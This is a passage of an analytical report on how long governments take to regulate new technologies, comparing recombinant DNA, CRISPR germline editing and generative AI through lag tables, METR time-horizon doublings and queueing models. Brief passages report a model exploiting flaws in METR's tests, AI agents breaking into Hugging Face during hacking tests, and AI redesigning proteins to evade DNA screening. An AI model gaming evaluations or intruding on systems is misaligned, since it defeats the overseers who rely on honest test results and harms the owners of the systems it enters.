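| Universities taught it in laboratory classes | 13 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Someone with school biology could use it | 13 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| It needed little money | 15 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
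| Companies performed it for a fee | 23 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

CRISPR spread three to twelve times faster than cloning by the last four measures, but at nearly the same speed by the first two, since trained biologists could use either technique within about three years. PCR spread nearly as fast as CRISPR despite arriving 27 years earlier, so the kind of technique may matter as much as its date.

Across all the techniques, Jackson and colleagues find that the time before someone with school biology could use a new technique fell by about 3% for each later year of invention. Fink and colleagues found a much slower decline, 1.1% a year, in the time technologies take to reach new countries. At the 3% rate, a technique from 2012 would spread to amateurs about three times as quickly as one from 1973.

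Part of this trend is the same artefact as in the data on adoption lags. The paper's latest references date from 2018, so it could hardly have recorded a wait of more than six years for CRISPR. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the effect minor, because the trend runs through the whole period. The older techniques partly support them. Companies took an average of 35 years to offer the techniques of 1937–69 as a service and 17 years for those of 1973–89, and a cut-off in 2018 can't explain much of that fall.

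The growth of the biotechnology industry can explain why cloning took 23 years to become available as a service and CRISPR took only two. Of the 19 techniques with a known date, 13 first became available as a service between 1989 and 2006, although their inventors had introduced them at various times from 1948 to 2000. Cloning took longer largely because few companies offered such services in the 1970s, whereas many did by 2012. This gave CRISPR a real advantage, but an industry that already exists cannot produce the same speed-up again.

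None of these milestones shows how long germline editing takes to mature, because a school pupil who can edit bacteria is nowhere near producing a healthy edited baby. Estimates of the time still needed vary widely. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, according to Undark, the biologist Max Berry said that a well-funded group working abroad could probably implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to one of the companies, thought the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. Three professional societies estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade".

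Germline editing will have taken 16 to 18 years to mature by Amato's estimate, and at least 23 by the societies' estimate. The American rider came after three and a half years, long before ordinary use. If the technology matured with He's experiment, because one determined scientist was enough to carry it out, it took 77 months. The American exposure gap is then minus 35 months, and China's is plus 27 months if its criminal provision is the first rule that counts.

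The harm people feared from recombinant DNA never appeared, so the hazard has no maturation time. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) estimates that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented danger to public health. The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years as this became clear. As with nuclear weapons in orbit, there is no exposure gap to calculate. But here the rule probably wasn't what prevented the harm, since the experiments remained safe under looser rules.

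There are no proper maturation times, so the only substitute is the number of years a technique took to spread. The elasticity b then depends almost entirely on what one counts to measure that spread. The table applies the formula from the first section to two measures of the spread of cloning and CRISPR.

| CRISPR rule and starting date | Lag, recombinant DNA and CRISPR | b, if school biology marks maturity (13 and 4 years) | b, if a bachelor's degree does (2 and 3 years) |
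|---|---|---|---|
| US rider, from first demonstration | 44 and 42 months | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| US rider, from first use in the organism of concern | 36 and 8 months | 1.28 | −3.7 |
| China's criminal provision, from first demonstration | 44 and 104 months | −0.73 | 2.1 |
| Oviedo Convention, from first demonstration | 44 and −151 months | no value | no value |

Whether the lag appears fixed depends on the starting date. The value of 0.04 in the first row strongly suggests a fixed lag, but the second row, which uses the same two rules and the same data on spread with a different starting date, gives a lag that shrinks more than proportionally. In the last column CRISPR is the slower technique, so most of the results change sign. The rows on China and Europe also compare an American rule with a foreign one, so they mix the effect of speed with the effect of the political system.

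### A funder with leverage

Differences in the law and in who paid for the research may explain the lags better than the speed of the technology does. In the 1970s the NIH funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects, so it could make a binding rule without persuading Congress. Scientists were also used to advice from NIH committees.

Despite this leverage, the NIH took 20 months from setting up its committee to issuing the guidelines, while Congress took six months in 2015. The NIH's power as a funder better explains why scientists obeyed a detailed rule that no legislature had passed than how quickly it acted. But when the letter of July 1974 asked for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, scientists everywhere complied until Asilomar without that pressure, though some disliked the halt.

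The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the whole response "remarkably swift". Berg gave several reasons. The scientists doing the work raised the warning despite their obvious interest in being left alone, and this won the public's trust. They wanted the research to continue and preferred to write the rules themselves. They also finished before a settled opposition had formed. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for germline editing, where people disagree about religion and ethics and some have money at stake.

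The conference also succeeded by narrowing its subject. Critics complained that it ignored biological warfare and the alteration of human embryos. Berg replies that these lay far in the future and that the participants had to deal with experiments scientists were already planning. The NIH guidelines therefore addressed laboratory accidents, and their short lag is weak evidence of how fast governments act against deliberate misuse.

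The NIH had almost no leverage over embryo editing because it had no embryo research funding to withdraw. Since 1996 another rider, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, had forbidden federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, according to the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*. (The institute opposes abortion and welcomed the new rider.) Congress therefore had to act through the FDA, whose permission even privately funded clinics need for a trial.

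Patents may now be the closest equivalent to the NIH's old leverage. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses several CRISPR technologies, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them for human germline modification. But universities do not need a written licence for internal research, and a patent offers little protection in a country where nobody enforces it.

### A cheap tool in many countries

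CRISPR was cheap from the start, and laboratories worldwide could use it. The scientist and entrepreneur Lucas Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. As one would therefore expect, calls for restraint worked less well than in 1974. At the Washington conference in December 2015, the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to edit babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed, but He Jiankui went ahead within three years.

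But a tool's spread to many countries mainly lengthens the wait for the last country to adopt a rule, and does not delay the first. Restrictions in the United States may even send the work elsewhere. Undark reports that a founder of Bootstrap Bio discussed gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules for clinical studies. It also reports that another company, Preventive, has considered experimenting in the United Arab Emirates.

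Regulators can also control germline editing through clinics, without controlling the tool itself. Anyone can order CRISPR materials, but a pregnancy from an edited embryo requires an IVF laboratory, just as someone building a virus from synthetic DNA usually needs a supplier. Most countries already license IVF laboratories. This makes germline editing easier to control than gene editing in general, and it may be one reason the three children He Jiankui edited as embryos are the only confirmed cases so far.

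### Laws already in place

Existing law explains the negative lags best. People had discussed altering human heredity for decades before CRISPR, and the drafters of Article 13 banned the act without naming a method. The ban therefore applied to CRISPR as soon as the technique existed. The same would have been true if CRISPR had appeared in 2002 or 2022, so within that range the speed of the technology could not affect whether the rule came in time.

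The American rider also refers to heritable changes rather than to any particular tool, so it covers newer methods such as base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Such broad wording has a drawback. Cohen and Adashi (2016), in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*, objected that the rider also stopped the FDA from considering a mitochondrial disease treatment in which doctors combine the mother's main DNA with healthy mitochondria (the cell's energy producers) from a donor's egg. They thought the ban cut short a discussion that Americans ought to have had.

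Existing laws don't fully explain the response, however. The FDA already required permission for a trial of edited embryos and would almost certainly have refused it, so the law was arguably adequate before Congress passed the rider. The spending bill gave opponents of embryo research an obvious way to pass a ban, and hardly anyone in 2015 wanted to sell edited embryos. The ban therefore required little sacrifice, like the 1967 ban on orbital weapons. If an industry had already backed the technology, the response might have taken much longer than six months.

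### Companies and the ten-year moratorium

That industry has begun to appear. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported in June that Bootstrap Bio, then about 18 months old, was raising money to work on editing embryos. In August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced the company Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, which NPR (2025) described as the first to make such plans public. Preventive followed, and its investors include the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Tie's company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. She then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and under independent ethical oversight.

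Medical demand for germline editing looks small, because couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by testing several IVF embryos and choosing a healthy one. Testing doesn't help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, but researchers estimated in 2019 that such couples have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. Some supporters, including Berry, therefore argue that the real purpose is enhancement, such as making children taller or more intelligent. Many scientists doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes.

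In May 2025 three societies representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists supporting measures, including stronger national and international bans, no funding for unauthorised work, and restricted access to equipment. The societies warn that a premature attempt could damage the credibility of their whole field. Like the American aviation firms of the 1920s, they want a rule partly to protect their business from other people's recklessness. In November, after reports about the new companies, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call.

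The 1974 moratorium lasted about seven months and ended once a conference had assessed the danger, whereas the proposed moratorium on germline editing would last a fixed number of years. Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the societies, said that scientists lack the tools to make germline editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". If research sped up several-fold, the evidence he wants might arrive in two or three years, but the moratorium would still run until 2035. A moratorium that ended when scientists met stated safety standards would adjust to the pace of research, though companies would have an incentive to claim early that the standards had been met.

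Research is moving in the companies' favour. In July 2026 Hunt reported on two studies in which scientists used base editing on very early human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist who was not involved, had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier but now thinks therapeutic use could become possible. Other scientists told Hunt that large obstacles remain. In *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, Stein (2026) reported in late September that Origin Genomics hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

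The companies could seek a change in the law or a way around it. Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to revise the rider. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, meant to give patients access to unapproved treatments. No court has decided whether such laws could cover an edited embryo.

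The rider is easier to remove than an ordinary statute because it expires with each funding law. In 2019 the House's draft omitted it. A committee restored it by voice vote that June, according to Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. The federal government is running on a temporary funding law that lasts until 11 December 2026, according to Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. Such laws normally keep the previous year's conditions, so the rider presumably remains in force until then. If Congress left it out of the next funding law, the FDA could again consider applications, and the United States would have no federal rule aimed specifically at edited babies, 14 years after the CRISPR paper.

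## Rules for generative AI since 2022 as a test at high technical speed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within about two months. Governments everywhere faced the same technology, improving at the same speed, so that speed can't explain why some took much longer than others to respond. The table shows the number of days from the release to the main legal steps.

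| Date | Step | Days after release | Who had to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2023 | China's rules on "deep synthesis" take effect | 41 | Providers of AI-generated text, images and sound |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy's privacy regulator restricts ChatGPT | 120 | OpenAI |
| 15 August 2023 | China's measures on generative AI take effect | 258 | Companies offering such services to the Chinese public |
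| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | 334 | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models, until January 2025 |
| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 373 | Nobody yet |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | 610 | Nobody yet, for models like ChatGPT's |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 976 | Developers of new models |
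| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties | 1,341 | The same developers |

### Old laws and new ones

The Italian regulator acted quickly because it needed no new law. It used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since May 2018. In response to the regulator's order, OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed how it handled their data, and reopened the service on 28 April 2023. If the hazard is the misuse of personal data, the binding rule came 54 months before ChatGPT. For other hazards, such as help with cyberattacks, the order did not end the lag.

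Old laws may also delay the technology itself. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, though developers there got access at the same time as Americans. Such delays have generally become rarer, perhaps because regulators have clarified how privacy law applies.

The 258-day figure for China leaves out the deep-synthesis rules, which regulators signed five days before ChatGPT came out. Its starting date is also doubtful, because OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China. Baidu, a Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the generative AI measures took effect, according to IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026). Baidu could comply quickly because it had already built content moderation and record-keeping for its search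 engine.

China regulated generative AI quickly, but not to hold the technology back. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), its priorities after ChatGPT were economic stimulus and regulatory flexibility, so that Chinese companies could catch up with American ones. The final measures were milder than the draft of April 2023.

The American order used a 1950 law on defence production to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, after less than 15 months. The definition of a governance lag used here does not cover revoked rules, but it makes more sense to treat the American lag for these models as still open. Congress has acted on one narrower hazard with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act came 30 months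 after ChatGPT's release, but more than seven years after such fakes began to spread online.

In the EU, the fairest figure for the governance lag on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, is 976 days, or 32 months. The AI Act was in force a year earlier, but developers of these models had no duties under it until then.

The EU's recognition lag is harder to date. Counting from the Commission's April 2021 proposal would make it minus 19 months, but that proposal mostly did not cover ChatGPT's hazards. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, explain that the proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and that models with almost unlimited uses didn't fit. Negotiators had to add a clause for them midway. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might have been largely ineffective against these models if they had taken off after it passed. Work on including them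 began before ChatGPT's release, since the negotiating position that national governments adopted six days after the release already covered general-purpose AI.

The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, while recent EU laws took about 20 months on average. This is hard to reconcile with a response lag that scales with the pace of technology. The new clause on generative AI models may have slowed the negotiations, since France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for these models in late 2023.

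### One researcher's count of six milestones

The broadest attempt to measure these lags is a single researcher's 2026 online study, which has not been peer-reviewed. It covers six milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein structure prediction. For each, the researcher dated the first official recognition and the first binding rule in China, the EU, the United States and Britain, using data from 2017 to the end of 2025.

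| Jurisdiction | Median governance lag | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months, or 31 months | GPT-4 5.0 months, ChatGPT 8.5, self-driving vehicles 9.5 |
| EU | Between 32.1 and 62.2 months | – |
| United States | No median yet | Self-driving vehicles 24 months |
| Britain | No median yet | – |

The two medians for China probably come from counting language models in two ways. The study describes the longer one as the result of a "collapsed" analysis. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 count separately, their short lags pull the median down to 10.2 months. If all language models count as one technology that began with GPT-3 in May 2020, the lag is 31 months, ending with the deep-synthesis rules of January 2023. China then has three entries, with a median of 31 months: 9.5 months for self-driving vehicles, 31 months for language models, and an unfinished lag for protein prediction.

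The European figures fit this explanation. August 2025 came 62.2 months after GPT-3's publication and 32.1 months after ChatGPT's release. But the explanation is reconstructed from the dates, not taken from the researcher's own account. If it is right, 10.2 months is the typical time between a product and a rule, and 31 months is the typical time between a technology and a rule. The second figure is closer to the governance lag as defined here.

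The United States and Britain have no median lag because too many of their cases were unfinished when the data ended. By then, no jurisdiction had a binding rule on the biological risks of AI like AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. The lag for AlphaFold 2 had reached 61 months, although the system itself has not been shown to cause serious harm in ordinary use.

The researcher also warns that the apparent speed-up among later milestones is probably an artefact. In the EU, the lag falls from 62 months for GPT-3 to 32 for ChatGPT and 29 for GPT-4, but all three lags end on 2 August 2025, when one set of duties began to apply.

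Other numbers in the study need similar care. It dates China's draft measures to about 170 days after ChatGPT's release, but regulators published them on 11 April 2023, after 132 days. It also concludes that AI adoption grew about 3.5 times faster than regulation, because the share of American businesses using AI rose 8.4-fold and regulation rose 2.4-fold. But the first rise took 32 months, and the second seems to be the one-year increase in American federal AI regulations from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024. Adoption grew about 2.2-fold per year, slightly slower than regulation.

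The study is more useful on what prompted governments to act. Regulatory events, binding or not, rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to one a month afterwards, although there was no major disaster. Public interest may have prompted governments to act instead, but the study's statistical tests could not show whether interest leads to rules or the two rise together.

Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* gives a median response time of about 67 months for AI, compared with 12 to 36 months for a new type of aircraft. As with Wedd's figure for the 737 MAX, the aviation agencies already had the powers they needed, so the comparison is unfair to lawmakers working on AI.

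### Counting in doublings

A lag in months doesn't show how far the technology moved in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time at tasks that take the expert an hour. Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

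METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Dividing a governance lag by this doubling time gives the number of doublings during the lag.

| Step | Lag in days | Doublings (range) | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order | 120 | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | 2-fold |
| Chinese generative AI measures | 258 | 2.0 (1.6–2.4) | 4-fold |
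| American executive order | 334 | 2.5 (2.1–3.1) | 6-fold |
| Agreement on the EU AI Act | 373 | 2.8 (2.3–3.5) | 7-fold |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 976 | 7.5 (6.1–9.1) | 175-fold |
| EU enforcement powers | 1,341 | 10.2 (8.3–12.5) | 1,200-fold |

The EU's lag of 32 months was shorter than the 44 months before the first binding American rule on recombinant DNA. But during those 32 months, the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate increased by a factor of about 175.

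Individual models give a similar result. The model behind the first ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, had a horizon of 36 seconds, according to *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces an older METR table. OpenAI's o3 reached 121 minutes, the longest horizon METR lists for any model released before August 2025. That is a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings, though the two figures come from different versions of the test.

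Progress was very uneven around the average. GPT-4 raised the horizon to about three and a half minutes on a single day in March 2023, a jump of about 2.5 doublings. The Italian order came 16 days later. A government that had taken 100 days would have acted before the jump, and one that took 258 days faced much the same models as Italy.

If AI sped up, a proportional lag would shorten and span the same number of doublings, while a fixed lag would last the same number of months and span more doublings. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons everywhere grew twice as fast as in the table, a fixed lag of 976 days would span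 15 doublings instead of 7.5. To keep the lag at 7.5 doublings, lawmakers would have to finish in 488 days.

Doublings are an unreliable unit, however, because their number depends on what one measures. Between the Wright brothers' first flights and the American law of 1926, the top speed of aeroplanes rose from about 30 to 280 miles an hour, roughly three doublings. The longest flight rose from 852 feet to nearly 2,000 miles, more than 13 doublings, but neither speed nor distance measures how dangerous flying was.

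Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of task AI can complete, greatly overstates what AI can do in real research work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added tasks that require judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

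The horizon has also become harder to measure. A correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cut recent values by up to 20%, which is only a third of a doubling. Cheating is a bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. METR also considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. The figure for the EU's enforcement powers is therefore partly an extrapolation, while the figure for the duties of August 2025 rests on measured models.

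Different hazards appear at different times. ChatGPT could make false statements about real people from the day it was released, so any delay in rulemaking left a period with no specific rule for that hazard. AI that could carry out a long cyberattack on its own came several years later.

### Putting duties off

The AI Act's strictest duties, which cover high-risk uses such as software that selects job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. 2 December 2027 is 1,828 days after ChatGPT's release. The 16-month delay would span almost four doublings at the rate METR measured up to 2025.

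The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* treats the EU's simplification of its AI rules as an adaptation that leaves its commitment to fundamental rights intact. The simplification is also an example of deliberate delay.

The EU's postponement took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, compared with 1,198 days for the AI Act itself. Postponing a duty is simpler than designing one, but both laws went through the same institutions and formal procedure, so the procedure itself did not require most of the Act's 1,198 days. The postponing law also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

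Some rules can be updated without a new law. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Reuel and Undheim criticise this threshold because better algorithms could produce equally capable models with less computing. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, contrary to their claim that the Act has no provision for revising it. This is faster than passing new legislation, but the Commission still has to notice that the threshold is out of date.

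### After the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The table separates binding rules that may cover such incidents from the voluntary steps that followed.

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to report serious incidents | Applies from August 2025 | Binding |
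| California's law on the most advanced models | In force since January 2026 | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Binding from then |
| METR's review of Anthropic | August to October 2026 | Voluntary |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Announced in September 2026 | No binding duties on developers |
| White House accord with six technology companies | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary |

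Lawmakers had passed all three binding laws before the break-in. The White House accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but as soft law it does not end a governance lag. Before the incidents, Bengio and colleagues had likewise found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

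METR's review of Anthropic shows one limit of voluntary oversight. According to Infobae, Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information in the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. A law could have let a regulator see the same information without publishing it.

The binding rules may not cover every incident either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the EU's reporting duty depends on the definition of a serious incident. The Act's general definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether that covers a break-in by agents that a company is still testing.

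If it does, the EU's rule was early for this hazard, despite the 7.5 doublings since ChatGPT. If we treat the Hugging Face attack as the point of maturity, the exposure gap is about minus 11 months, or plus three weeks when measured to the date the Commission could enforce the duty.

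## What several-fold faster discovery would do to the gap

AI widens the exposure gap for engineered pathogens and other hazards only if it makes those hazards mature much sooner. The size of the speed-up therefore matters as much as how much the governance lag changes in response.

### How large the speed-up could be

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its forecast of a century's progress in less than ten years on a difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. They expect total research effort to grow far faster than it does now once AI does about as much of the world's research as people do.

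Their estimate of how fast AI is improving multiplies three trends. Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train leading models. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year, and improvements made after the main training contribute roughly another factor of 3. Together these have the same effect as increasing computing power more than 30-fold each year. This total is very uncertain because the range for recent growth in computing power is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Even if the other two factors were exact, the total could be anywhere from about 14-fold to 106-fold.

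More thinking also doesn't produce proportionally more discoveries if researchers have to wait for experiments. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in 2026. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of the ingredients for a protein by 40%. Running thousands of tests at once saves a lot of time, but each round has to finish before its results can guide the next, and people still had to keep the laboratory running. The same article reports that AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. We can't infer from either result how much sooner a dangerous technology would mature.

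A simple formula gives the limit that slow steps impose. If AI cannot shorten a share u of the development time and makes the rest k times faster, the overall speed-up is

s = 1 / (u + (1 − u) / k)

| Share of development time that AI cannot shorten | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

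For a technology to mature ten times faster, the steps that AI cannot speed up must take no more than a tenth of the original time. Few technologies that need long physical tests will meet this condition. A weapon might come closer to meeting it than a medicine, since an attacker can skip safety trials.

The closest thing to a measured speed-up is in AI research, where METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. AI research is a favourable case because researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, and the faster improvement may have other causes, such as more computing power. A fivefold speed-up in biotechnology would therefore be well beyond anything measured so far, though only half of what the century-in-a-decade forecast implies.

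### A lag in two parts

Suppose a hazard matures in 20 years and gets its first binding rule just in time, also after 20 years. Recognizing the hazard takes 15 of those years, and responding takes the other 5. Recognition time shrinks in proportion as the technology speeds up, because accidents and other evidence come sooner, but response time stays the same. If the technology develops five times faster (s = 5), recognition takes 3 years and the governance lag is 8 years. The hazard now matures in 4 years, so the rule arrives 4 years late.

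The government has cut its lag by 12 years, from 20 to 8, but the relative gap has doubled from 1 to 2 and the rule arrives 4 years late, so people are less well protected than before. The elasticity formula gives b = ln(20/8) / ln(5), or about 0.57.

The result depends heavily on how the 20 years divide between recognition and response. The table keeps s at 5.

| Recognition and response before the speed-up | Governance lag after it | Exposure gap | Relative gap | Implied b |
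|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 years | 4 years | 0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 19 and 1 | 4.8 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 15 and 5 | 8 years | 4 years | 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 and 10 | 12 years | 8 years | 3 | 0.32 |
| 5 and 15 | 16 years | 12 years | 4 | 0.14 |
| 0 and 20 | 20 years | 16 years | 5 | 0 |

Recognition took up about 55% of the American lag for recombinant DNA and more than 85% for CRISPR and aviation, so a split of 15 years for recognition and 5 for the rest is within the range of past cases. But it is optimistic to assume that all of the recognition lag shrinks. If 10 of the 15 years are the time a disease takes to appear after exposure, only 5 years can shrink, and the lag after the speed-up is 16 years instead of 8.

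If the technology develops s times as fast, the exposure gap under the 15-and-5 split is 5 − 5/s years. That is 2.5 years at twice the speed, 4 years at five times and 4.5 years at ten times, and it never reaches 5. The relative gap is (15 + 5s) / 20, which has no upper limit. Going from a fivefold to a tenfold speed-up adds only half a year to the exposure gap but raises the relative gap from 2 to 3.25.

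### Years of exposure and ungoverned technical steps

Whether that last increase matters depends on how the harm comes about. If about the same number of people try to make a pathogen each year, a gap of 4.5 years is only slightly worse than a gap of 4 years. The same is true of laboratory accidents if the number of laboratories doesn't change.

Technical steps matter more when each one creates a new way of doing harm or defeats existing safeguards. If discovery runs five times faster (s = 5), a 4-year exposure gap contains as much technical progress as 20 years did before. By the time a legislature passes a rule, the technology may have changed so much since drafting began that the rule no longer fits.

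DNA suppliers use screening software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. According to the Hindustan Times, a study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that AI could redesign some proteins so that the software missed their sequences. The researchers ran the tests on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. A law requiring suppliers to check orders against a fixed list would then have been out of date. But the screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, without waiting for any law, so defenders can sometimes keep up with a technical advance even when lawmakers cannot.

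Some steps are also hard to reverse. Once laboratories have bought a machine or scientists have published a method, a later rule can control less. The number of such steps taken before the rule exists therefore matters, even if the gap lasts only a few months.

### More hazards than lawmakers can handle

Faster discovery would also bring hazards closer together in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that hard decisions will arrive "in rapid succession". It lists nine kinds of challenge, including new weapons and disputes over resources in space, and adds a category for those nobody has foreseen. A government might respond in proportion to any one of these alone and still fail when they arrive together, because the same committees, experts and officials have to deal with all of them.

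Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly delays can build up. Suppose an agency handles one hazard at a time and can complete c rules a year on average, while a new hazards arrive each year. If arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average time from a hazard's arrival to its rule is

W = 1 / (c − a)

OSHA's 58 workplace safety standards in 30 years come to about two a year. With c = 2, the waits are as follows.

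| New hazards a year | Average time to a rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 2 years |
| 1.8 | 5 years |
| 1.9 | 10 years |
| 2 or more | Keeps growing |

These figures illustrate how badly an agency near capacity copes with extra work. They are not estimates of OSHA's actual delays, because OSHA works on several standards at once. When the number of hazards rises from 1 to 1.8 a year, the wait becomes five times as long. If the technologies are also maturing 1.8 times faster, b is about −2.7, so the lag grows as technology speeds up. At five hazards a year, the agency falls behind by three a year and has about 30 waiting after a decade. To keep the lag proportional at that rate, it would have to complete ten rules a year instead of two.

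An agency can shorten the wait for an urgent hazard by moving it to the front of the queue, as OSHA did when it delayed some standards to concentrate on another, but the other hazards then wait longer. A broad rule helps more because it can cover many new hazards at once. Some hazards will also turn out to be harmless or fall to an agency with spare capacity.

Governments can also lose capacity. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that staff and budget cuts have stalled important biosecurity work at the US Department of Health and Human Services, and that Congress is passing fewer bills than ever. If so, the queue could lengthen even if science does not speed up.

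### AI as an aid to rule-makers

AI might increase that capacity. It would help most with reading, analysis and drafting, and least where people have to agree.

| Step | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a hazard | Search research papers and accident reports for warning signs | Waiting for slow harms to appear |
| Analysis | Compare studies and draft cost estimates | Collecting data from companies, running tests |
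| Consultation | Sort comments and draft replies | Giving people time to read the proposal and respond |
| Drafting | Write alternatives and look for conflicts with other laws | Deciding what the rule should do |
| Negotiation and voting | Suggest compromises | Building trust, winning a majority |
| Court review | Find precedents and prepare arguments | Hearings, judges' deliberation, appeals |

Governments have begun to test such uses. In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials had. The trial covered only one step, so it doesn't show whether a rule would arrive sooner.

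In the two-part example, suppose that analysis, drafting and sorting comments take 3 of the 5 response years, and that AI makes this work five times faster. The response then takes 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 years, so the governance lag at s = 5 falls from 8 years to 5.6, and the exposure gap from 4 years to 1.6. This is a large improvement, but the rule is still late, because the government would have to complete the whole response in one year to be on time.

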